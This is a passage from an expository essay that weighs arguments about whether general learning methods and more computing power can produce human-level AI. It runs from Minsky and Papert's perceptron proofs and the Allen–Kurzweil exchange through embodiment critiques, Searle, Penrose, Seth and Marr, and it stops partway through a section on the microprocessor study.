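Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Longer training or a faster computer can't help, because the right weights do not exist. The three-unit network described earlier avoids the contradiction because its output unit weighs the signals of the hidden units instead of the raw inputs.

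The perceptrons that Minsky and Papert analysed were more powerful than a lone unit. Each had a set of fixed detectors, which each looked at part of a picture and answered yes or no, and a final unit that added up the weighted answers. Training changed only the final weights. A detector that can see both inputs makes XOR easy, so the important question was how much of the picture each detector needed to see. Detectors that see only three points each are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, because a figure is not convex exactly when some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it.

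Small detectors can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. The proof compares four figures that differ only at their two ends. For example, each figure could be three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If one stroke goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece. If both go up, the bottom line is separate, and if both go down, the top line is.

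Suppose every detector is too small to cover both ends, and let S be the perceptron's weighted total minus its threshold when both strokes are up. The figure is then in two pieces, so S must be zero or less. Turning only the left stroke down changes the total by some amount a and joins the pieces, so S + a must be above zero. Turning only the right stroke down changes the total by b and also joins the pieces, so S + b must be above zero. Since no detector covers both ends, turning both strokes down changes the total by exactly a + b. Both a and b are greater than −S, so S + a + b is greater than −S, which is at least zero. The perceptron therefore classifies the figure as one piece when it is in two. This is the same proof as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

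Minsky and Papert extended the result to detectors that can look anywhere but only at a limited number of points. For a 100-by-100 grid whose opposite edges join up, each detector would have to look at many hundreds of points. They also thought that people made too much of the theorem that perceptron training eventually finds the right weights if they exist, since trying every possible setting would eventually find them too. The training time is what matters, and for some geometric problems it grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture.

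Minsky and Papert also observed that perhaps a hundred groups had tried machines of this general kind, which usually did well on very simple problems and got rapidly worse on harder ones. Making the machines bigger or running them for longer seldom helped much. Minsky and Papert concluded that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They argued that this applies even to people, who can learn almost anything, because human brains already have a lot of structure, culture supplies more, and children still take years to become good general learners.

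### What the proofs left open

Minsky and Papert suspected that the extension to networks with several trainable layers would be "sterile", but they presented this as an intuitive judgement for other researchers to confirm or reject. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, which the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* call the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI. Papert accepted part of the blame in *One AI or Many?* (1988), where he retold the episode as the story of Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He admitted that they had shown "something much less" than the death of neural networks, and that one of the book's suggestions was misleading.

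Minsky conceded less in an undated online comment under his name. He said, correctly, that backpropagation doesn't refute any of the theorems, because almost all of them are about whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. He also claimed, though he said he had no decent proof, that even a multilayer network without loops could not tell whether a picture contains more than one object unless it had about as many layers as the picture has points.

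This claim appears to be wrong. A network can begin with the pairs of neighbouring black points, then work out which points have a path of up to two steps between them, then four, then eight. Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks, for every possible midpoint, whether both halves of the path exist, and the second checks whether any midpoint passed. A picture of 10,000 points needs 14 doublings, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, so about 30 layers are enough, far fewer than 10,000. The network would be very wasteful, with around a trillion units for each doubling, and training might never find its weights.

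The theorems show that making a machine bigger can be useless if its design is wrong, which counts against the crudest version of premise 4. But the remedy for XOR was fairly general. People added trainable layers and found a rule for training them, without needing a theory of each task.

### The record of doing it by design

Researchers who think the principles of intelligence must be discovered first have not yet found them, and they have had failures too. CYC, the project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer, began in 1984, and its leader, Douglas Lenat, predicted that it would have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. In a sceptical review of AI, the computer scientist Peter Kassan reports that Lenat's main collaborator left in 1994 and said a year later that people generally viewed CYC as a failure.

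Kassan was just as doubtful about imitating the brain. He argued that neuroscience had no unifying theory, so builders didn't know what to build, and that the faster hardware promised by Moore's law would not provide the software. He calculated that a program with one line of code for each synapse in the human cortex would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and put the chance of completing it at "effectively zero". He recognised that the program might be simple and the complexity might all be in the data, but he thought this distinction unimportant. It has turned out to be very important, because developers write fairly short programs for large networks, and training then determines billions of weights that no programmer has to write or check. Kassan's calculation is a good argument against programming a mind by hand, but it assumes that a learning rule could not produce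 most of the complexity.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that understanding the mind gets harder as researchers learn more. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would far exceed human abilities by about 2045. The research group AI Impacts outlines their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all of these unlikely by 2045. They thought even duplication would require scientific understanding, because researchers with a good scan would still need to know how the brain's parts behave.

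They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons. This could keep progress from accelerating even if research capacity grows exponentially. For example, if each advance takes twice as much work as the one before and capacity doubles every two years, the field keeps making one advance every two years.

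Kurzweil (2011) replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments. Allen had objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas behaves although nobody can predict the path of a single particle. Allen had also said that such trends work until they don't. Kurzweil replied that when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, researchers looked for another technology and the growth in computing continued. These arguments are reasonable defences of a trend in hardware, but the dispute was mainly about understanding the brain.

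Kurzweil estimated that the genome, without its repetitions, holds about 50 million bytes of information, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). About half of that was for the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code. He reasoned that if so little information produces 100 trillion connections, the brain must repeat the same designs many times. He thought the cortex had around a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, and that researchers would need to understand how one type works and how the copies connect, rather than study every circuit separately.

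The biologist PZ Myers, in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, objected that the genome contains molecular tools and the rules for when to use them, not the brain's design. The brain grows through cell interactions that biologists mostly don't understand. Kurzweil's million lines of code can be so few because they leave out the chemistry, which a programmer would also need to simulate to run them. Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and said he had used it only to estimate the brain's complexity.

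Allen and Kurzweil disagreed less about premise 4 than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought that builders would need to learn a great deal about how minds process information, but they differed over how quickly they would learn it. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had given too little support for anyone to judge his argument. Progress may be slow and the goal far away, but nobody can work out whether it will be reached by a given date without measuring both the rate of progress and the distance left.

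Kurzweil also said that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Fifteen years later, this looks like the most important point in the exchange. Language models drew little on new discoveries about the brain, so a brake on neuroscience need not slow AI by the same amount. Allen and Greaves considered AI built from scratch and expected the brake to slow it too, but they said less about why.

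### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), an AI theorist, argues that we cannot predict when AGI will arrive from measurements of the brain's computing, however accurate they are. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* partly in answer to a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It is mostly a dialogue, and Yudkowsky invented the lines he gives to Moravec.

Forecasters usually assume that human-level AI needs a fixed number of operations per second, N, and calculate when computers will reach it. Yudkowsky objects that N depends on how much people know about building minds. To find the date, a forecaster would need to know how much computing power will be available, how fast knowledge will grow, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Only the first has a reliable graph. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware requirement must be falling while the supply of hardware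 rises. The supply will eventually meet the requirement, but nobody knows when.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the brain's energy use of about 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their numbers of operations seems more sensible only because we know so little about how brains use their operations and how the first human-level AI will use its own.

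A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, Yudkowsky notes, so whatever the brain does in a moment of perception must take no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by having huge numbers of cells work at once. A computer chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their jobs in turn, but many slow machines can't generally imitate a fast one, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a skilled enough builder could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, though he thinks the first builders to succeed might use more.

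The comparison with watts is a little unfair. If premises 2 and 3 are true, a machine with as much computing power as the brain could in principle run the brain's own computation, so a builder with complete knowledge would need no more computing power than the brain has. The brain's 20 watts set no such limit on energy, because a chip may use far more energy for the same operation. But today's builders don't have complete knowledge and may need much more computing power than the brain has, so this flaw in the comparison doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion about dates.

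The invented Moravec replies that evolution found human intelligence without foresight, so competent engineers with the same amount of computing shouldn't find the problem too difficult. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, existing supercomputers should already have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders.

### Whether hardware brings the methods with it

Yudkowsky treats knowledge and computing power as separate quantities, which several people challenged in the comments under his post. Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, and argued that hardware growth explains more of the progress. More computing lets researchers run more experiments and makes previously hopeless methods attractive. He added that new algorithms don't work well on old hardware. If he is right, many new methods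 appear because the hardware for them has arrived, so a graph of hardware growth also partly tracks the growth of knowledge.

Mark Xu suggested that every method has a range in which more computing power improves it, and that above this range the gains become small. On his account, old and new methods perform about equally well when computing power is scarce. The new method's main advantage is that it keeps improving with extra computing power after the old one has levelled off.

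Paul Christiano's figures from computer chess fit this fairly well. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winning program, Fritz, used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of that computing by a factor of well over 1,000. So hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. But software looks far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far.

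Vanessa Kosoy doubted that the pattern is general. She asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with the language model GPT-3 on any amount of hardware. She also saw no reason for a smooth relation between computing and performance to hold across very different kinds of methods. Charlie Steiner thought that advances in software could change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude. An error that large would undermine the hardware forecasts, since 20 orders of magnitude are about 66 doublings, which would take 66 to 100 years at the doubling times Bostrom considered.

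Shulman's reply gives forecasters a good reason to pay attention to hardware. But even if computing power drives most progress in AI, we can't tell from this how much progress remains before a machine can do what a human mind does.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks people also measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has encountered before. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent, unless its designers built in knowledge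 of the game. He objected to measuring skill alone because developers can produce it by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. In the same paper, he proposed a test made of puzzles, each with only a few worked examples.

On this definition, a network that gets better at many tasks because it has seen more examples of them has not necessarily become more intelligent. A supporter of the sufficiency claim can reply that some large networks, once trained, pick up a new task from a few examples. Whether that makes them intelligent on this definition depends partly on whether the vast amount of text they were trained on counts as experience. The definition matters even to somebody interested only in competence, because people keep meeting tasks for which nobody has collected any data, and a slow learner will be bad at those.

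Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence by getting larger. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that would pursue a different approach, in which networks learn from video and other sensory data, predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable details, and use those predictions to plan. Sutton also criticized language models in his interview with Patel. He argued that predicting text gives a model no real goal in the world and no way to find out whether what it said was right. Both men still expect intelligence to come mostly from learning, so they dispute the current training method more than the idea that a general method will be enough.

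The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus departs further from the sufficiency claim. He has argued for decades that networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, like those in algebra or ordinary computer programs. In 2025 he cited the success of models that write and run code as support, since the code does symbolic work that the network does unreliably by itself. He has a point, but the models learned to write that code through training, without first being given a separate theory of reasoning.

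## The view that a network also needs a body, a culture or living cells

Some critics think a network in a data centre needs not only a good training method but also a body that acts in the world, a culture to learn from, or living cells. People often conflate these objections. Critics who ask for a body or a culture mostly dispute premise 4, though a few deny premise 1. Critics who think it matters what a network is made of deny premise 2 or 3, but most of them are talking about consciousness or understanding, which leaves open how much a machine can do.

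### Skilled coping and background knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the early 1960s, while he was teaching at MIT. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he mainly criticised programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. He later distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver responds to the road without consulting a rule. Dreyfus thought most human expertise is skilled coping of this kind, in which people see what matters in a situation without going through the alternatives.

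Rules also depend on background knowledge. A driver should stop at a red light unless a police officer is waving the traffic through, but should still stop if the officer is waving at somebody else. Each exception has further exceptions. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this problem because their bodies, goals and culture give them a sense of the situation, which they don't store as a list of facts. The CYC project was an attempt to write such a list.

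CYC's history supports Dreyfus, but his argument is weaker against neural networks, because nobody has to write their rules for traffic lights. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that networks avoid some of the problems of symbolic programs, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a similar body. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and which one seems natural depends partly on the learner's concerns. People group chairs together because they sit on them, but a learner that never sits might group chairs with tables because both have legs.

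### Robots without a central model

In the 1980s, most mobile robots used their cameras to build a detailed model of the room, planned a route through the model and then moved. This was slow, and the model went out of date when somebody walked past. Rodney Brooks built his robots at MIT in layers instead. In one early robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby objects, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, and the higher layers could override the lower ones. The robot kept no model of the whole room, because it could sense the room again.

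These robots got around real offices with very little computing power. This suggests that some competence comes from continual contact with the world, so a forecaster who counts only a brain's computing may be measuring the wrong thing. But avoiding desks falls far short of reasoning or conversation. Brooks's later humanoid robot, Cog, was meant to develop by interacting with people, but it never came close to a child's abilities.

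Brooks thinks faster computers hid the problem. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes him on why researchers kept treating thought as computation for so long: "Moore's law just kept feeding us". Researchers took the improvement in their machines as progress towards intelligence, but Brooks suspects it may not have been.

### Mitchell's fourth fallacy

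Mitchell describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. The fourth is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She compares modern networks to a brain in a vat, because they take in data passively and produce outputs without acting on the world through a body. She finds the same assumption in forecasts based on the brain's computing capacity.

Mitchell cites neuroscientists who have found that the brain structures involved in thinking have many links to those that control sensing and movement. She also cites psychologists and linguists who have argued that many abstract concepts rest on models of the body, which show up in metaphors such as "grasping" an idea. She thinks that emotions and social life also help make human intelligence possible, and doubts that anyone can separate them from it.

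This evidence about how humans think gives builders a reason to study the body, but it doesn't show that a machine must reach the same abilities in the same way. Mitchell does not deny premise 1. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, says she does not think that anything beyond the brain is responsible for intelligence. She argues that researchers will struggle to understand intelligence unless they study the brain as part of a body in a particular environment.

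Dan Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, takes the stronger view. He argues that even a robot has no body in the relevant sense, because embodiment is a history of relations with an environment that develops through natural selection. By this definition, engineers can't give a network a body by attaching cameras and motors. But the definition doesn't identify any task at which a robot would have to fail, so it has little bearing on competence.

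### What systems without bodies have done since

Dreyfus was right about the forecasts he first attacked. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that such predictions would fail. He also observed that no program yet played decent chess, and then lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. He complained, fairly, that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess, but he had expected chess programs to run into serious limits.

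He was more clearly wrong about language and perception. The 1972 book sorted intelligent activities by how far people could reduce them to rules. He put riddles, context-dependent translation, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns in the least formal group, and he did not expect computer programs to manage them. Systems without bodies now do all of these, often very well. Some of Mitchell's examples are out of date too. In 2021 she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject.

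Dreyfus's defenders can reply that these systems succeeded only after researchers gave up the rules he had criticised. He said in 2007 that he had won, and he was probably right about symbolic AI. The claim that a learner needs a human-like body has held up much less well, since networks can now translate and converse, which were among the tasks that seemed to depend most on a shared human life. Networks may still benefit indirectly from bodies, because the people who wrote their training text had them, but even then the network itself would not need one.

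Mitchell's paper also quotes Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. Robots have improved at these skills, partly through training that didn't involve a body. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though it acknowledged that the system made mistakes. The developers started with a network trained on images and text, then trained it further on data that included recordings of robots at work. The robots benefited from what the network had learned without a body, but the developers still needed data from robots, and tidying a bedroom is a small part of what a child can do. The result fits the milder view, that physical skills require physical experience,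 better than the view that all intelligence has to begin with a body.

### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

A person who grew up alone would not invent algebra, or probably even language. Much of what we call human intelligence consists of methods that other people worked out and passed on. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested whether humans have a special ability to learn from each other or are more intelligent than apes in general. If humans are more intelligent in general, young children who haven't started school should beat apes by about the same margin on every kind of task, but if the difference is mainly social, they should be ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones.

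The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of hidden rewards, compare quantities and choose or use tools. In the social tasks, they had to follow someone's gaze, understand gestures, work out what someone was trying to do, and copy a solution they had been shown. Testing each participant took three to five hours, spread over several days.

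| Proportion of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks overall | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Social tasks overall | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Understanding and using communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Working out what others see or intend | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

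The largest difference was in learning from a demonstration, though this score came from only three trials per participant. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for taking part in a culture, which help children acquire their other abilities. Humans ran the tests for all three species, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage, but the researchers replied that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that this mattered much. They also admitted that the children did better on physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause without handling a tool. Perhaps humans are especially good at understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

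The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a two-and-a-half-year-old child who matches them may already be learning faster about the physical world. The study is therefore stronger evidence that social learning matters than that general learning ability doesn't matter.

On Bostrom's account, humans have a small inborn addition that whales lack. It could be a readiness to learn from other people, which would let each generation build on what the last one knew. If so, a large brain and a general learning rule are not enough without a culture and some way to absorb it.

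### Whether text and video can supply a culture

A supporter of the sufficiency claim can accept nearly all of this and reply that a network can absorb culture through text and video. A child has to follow an adult's gaze to find out which object the adult is naming, but a network can learn how people use the name from thousands of sentences and captioned pictures. The network may therefore not need the social skills that Herrmann and her colleagues measured. It also receives far more written culture than any person could read.

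This is a strong reply, and it turns part of the objection into support for the most careful version of the claim, which already includes rich experience. If much of human ability comes from culture, then a network that absorbs that culture may need less of what evolution built into brains. But people have never written down everything they know. An apprentice baker learns how dough should feel, and someone watching corrects mistakes. Video shows the baker's hands but doesn't record how hard they press. Absorbing existing knowledge is also different from adding to it, which usually means trying something to see whether it works.

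The reply also makes the date harder to predict from hardware. In 1965, even a computer as fast as today's would have had very little digital text to learn from, and nobody could have used Moore's law to predict when more would be available.

### The Chinese room

John Searle argues against "strong AI" with a thought experiment about understanding. A man who speaks English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the instructions to match the symbols by their shapes and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he has done everything that a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding.

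Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, put the conclusion in terms of intentionality, the property a thought has of being about something. He held that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers, and that any machine with intentionality would need causal powers equal to the brain's. So he accepts premise 1 and thinks a machine could have a mind, but he denies premise 2 as an account of understanding. He does not dispute premise 2 as an account of competence, because the room's answers are all correct.

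According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, instructions and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that the man would be running a second process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a computer can run one program inside another. Both sides rely on intuitions about a feat no human could perform, because the instructions would be far too long to memorise.

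The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* also lists a reply in which the program simulates the neurons of a native Chinese speaker, which brings the case much closer to a neural network. Searle responded by changing the room so that the man opens and closes valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. But a brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron in it does.

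Searle also argued that simulating a process is different from having it, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A commenter on the blog post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really does add. Competence is more like addition than like a storm, because other mathematicians can check and use a valid proof from a simulated mathematician, whether or not the simulation understood anything.

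### Penrose on thought that no computer can copy

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that human thought includes steps no computer can carry out. If he is right, computers will lack some human abilities as well as consciousness.

Penrose started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any set of rules that a computer could follow, that covers ordinary arithmetic and that proves only true statements. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would have proved something false, so they can't prove it, and it is therefore true. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, but a computer limited to the rules can never prove it. Penrose concluded that no set of rules captures what mathematicians do. He inferred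 that conscious understanding depends on physics that a computer can't simulate, and his quantum proposal with Stuart Hameroff was an attempt to find that physics in the brain. In effect he denies premise 3, because in his view artificial units running on an ordinary computer could not do what neurons do.

The usual reply is that the mathematician has to know that the rules prove only true statements. If some enormous program did match a human mathematician's abilities, nobody could look through it and be certain that it never makes an error, and human mathematicians make errors themselves. Without that certainty, a person can't see that the program's Gödel statement is true either. Most logicians think this reply is right, and it leaves Penrose without a clear example of something that people can prove and computers can't.

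### Seth's biological naturalism

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He treats intelligence as a separate question, and in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* he says that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. He therefore denies premise 2 for consciousness but does not predict that networks will fail at tasks.

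Seth's positive case begins with the brain's job of keeping the body alive. The brain constantly predicts and regulates things like heart rate and blood oxygen, and Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from these predictions. He traces the same drive to stay alive to the chemistry inside each cell. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, the philosopher Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

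Some of Seth's supporting arguments could also apply to intelligence. One example, which he borrows from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder, is the governor on old steam engines. It had two heavy balls that swung outwards as the engine sped up, which closed a valve and slowed the engine down. The governor controlled the speed without calculating anything, and Seth thinks much of what the brain does may be similar. But a sensor and a computer can also control an engine, as they do in modern cars. So even if the brain doesn't compute, a computer may be able to do the same job.

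Another argument concerns energy. A program runs identically on different computers only because the hardware keeps correcting small physical errors, which takes power. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to do this, so any computation they do is probably inseparable from the cells that do it. If so, copying a particular brain into a computer would be very hard. This would not rule out building a different system that has the same abilities but uses more electricity.

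Seth does allow that consciousness might be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. If it is necessary, an unconscious machine should fail at some task however much its builders train it, and someone would have to identify that task.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Defenders of premises 2 and 3 often appeal to a thought experiment associated mainly with David Chalmers. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves the same way. The surgeons then replace the other neurons one by one until the whole brain is silicon. The person still behaves as before and still claims to be conscious. It would be strange if consciousness had faded during the operation without changing what the person said or did, so Chalmers concludes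 that the silicon brain is conscious too.

Seth reports several objections. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If consciousness depends on living material, it would change as the surgeons worked, and the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that the silicon parts could match the neurons, because metabolism, electric fields and fine timing affect how neurons behave. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Seth adds that some neurons apparently fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. He thinks a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too, and that the argument therefore fails at the first step.

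Block's objection matters only for consciousness. If every part responds exactly as the original did, the whole brain's behaviour must stay the same, and competence is a matter of behaviour. The other objections bear on competence because they cast doubt on whether anyone could build such parts. But competence does not require a perfect match. Real neurons are noisy, they die, and their chemistry changes with a fever or a cup of coffee, yet people usually go on thinking well enough. A silicon part would only have to stay within the variation that a working brain tolerates, though it might still need to be much more complicated than the units in today's networks.

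So the thought experiment supports fairly well the idea that silicon could be as competent as a brain, if someone could make good enough parts. Like whole brain emulation, it doesn't support premise 4, because the surgeons copy the organisation of a brain that already works.

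## Does explaining intelligence by neurons show how to build it?

The surgeons who replace neurons with silicon could produce a machine as competent as a person without knowing how to design one. Likewise, someone can be right about reductionism and not know how to build an intelligent machine or when anyone will.

### Why the laws are not enough

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including our brains, but denied that a scientist who knows these laws can "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few particles, so each level of complexity needs its own research and concepts. He therefore did not regard psychology as applied biology, or biology as applied chemistry.

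One of Anderson's examples begins with ammonia, a molecule of one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively, so the pyramid has a negative end and a positive end. As a student, Anderson found this strange, because his professor taught that nothing in a steady state can have two such ends. The relevant laws treat left and right alike, and a steady state must have the same symmetry as the laws. But ammonia doesn't stay in one position. The nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side about 30 billion times a second, and the true steady state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image.

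Someone who had studied only ammonia might expect other molecules to turn inside out too. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so only a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it turning at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do it, and the ones made by living things all spiral in the same direction. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but a chemist who wants to describe sugar has to ignore the symmetrical mixture and treat the direction of the spiral as fixed.

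Anderson also discussed superconductivity, in which some very cold materials conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists knew every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did. Nobody could have used those laws to calculate how long the explanation would take.

These examples show that reductionism does not guarantee the constructive claim. The claim can still hold in some cases, since engineers who understand transistors design working computers from them. Anderson expected building up from the parts to be "all but impossible" in general, but he also warned that complexity in physics might have no useful parallel with complexity in biology. People can also sometimes produce something they can't derive. They discovered superconductivity in 1911, by cooling mercury, before they had the laws that explain it.

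### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the parts and their laws, even with unlimited time and ability. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the parts, but only by simulating the system step by step.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a good example of weak emergence. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Four live cells in a square never change, but one arrangement of five keeps changing unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles down. People learned this number by running the program, and it would be very hard to guess from the rules.

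Intelligence could be hard to forecast even if it is only weakly emergent. Suppose the only way to find out whether a certain network will become intelligent is to train it. Anyone who can do this already has the hardware and the method, so the result comes too late to help predict when intelligence will be built.

This rules out forecasts that start from neurons, but not every forecast. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and researchers who measure many networks may find similar regularities. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) describes one kind, the scaling laws that relate a network's performance to its size, data and training compute. But the evidence for these laws comes from experiments on networks, and no one could have worked them out from the fact that brains are made of neurons.

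There may also be obstacles that neither more data nor more effort can remove. *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that under certain conditions a system can be too complex for anyone to explain by its parts, even if physicalism is true. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) suggests that this may limit neuroscientists' attempts to match behaviour to brain measurements. Codes illustrate how this could happen. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the result. It is uncertain whether the brain is like this, since people design codes to be hard to reverse, but the brain did not evolve to be hard to explain.

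### Marr's levels and the microprocessor

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, thought that a full explanation of an information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents information, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. Marr's example was a cash register. The problem it solves is adding up prices. It might do this by adding digits from the right and carrying, and its maker could use metal wheels or transistors. Someone who examined only the wheels would struggle to see why a shop needs a machine that adds rather than multiplies.

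In *Vision* (1982), Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Moravec had used flight to argue that engineers should get the power first and learn the aerodynamics later. The two analogies are compatible because Marr's is about explaining flight and Moravec's is about achieving it.

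Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers can learn from the machinery alone. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers, because engineers already understand it completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. This wiring map was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as an animal's behaviours and studied the simulated chip with standard neuroscience methods.

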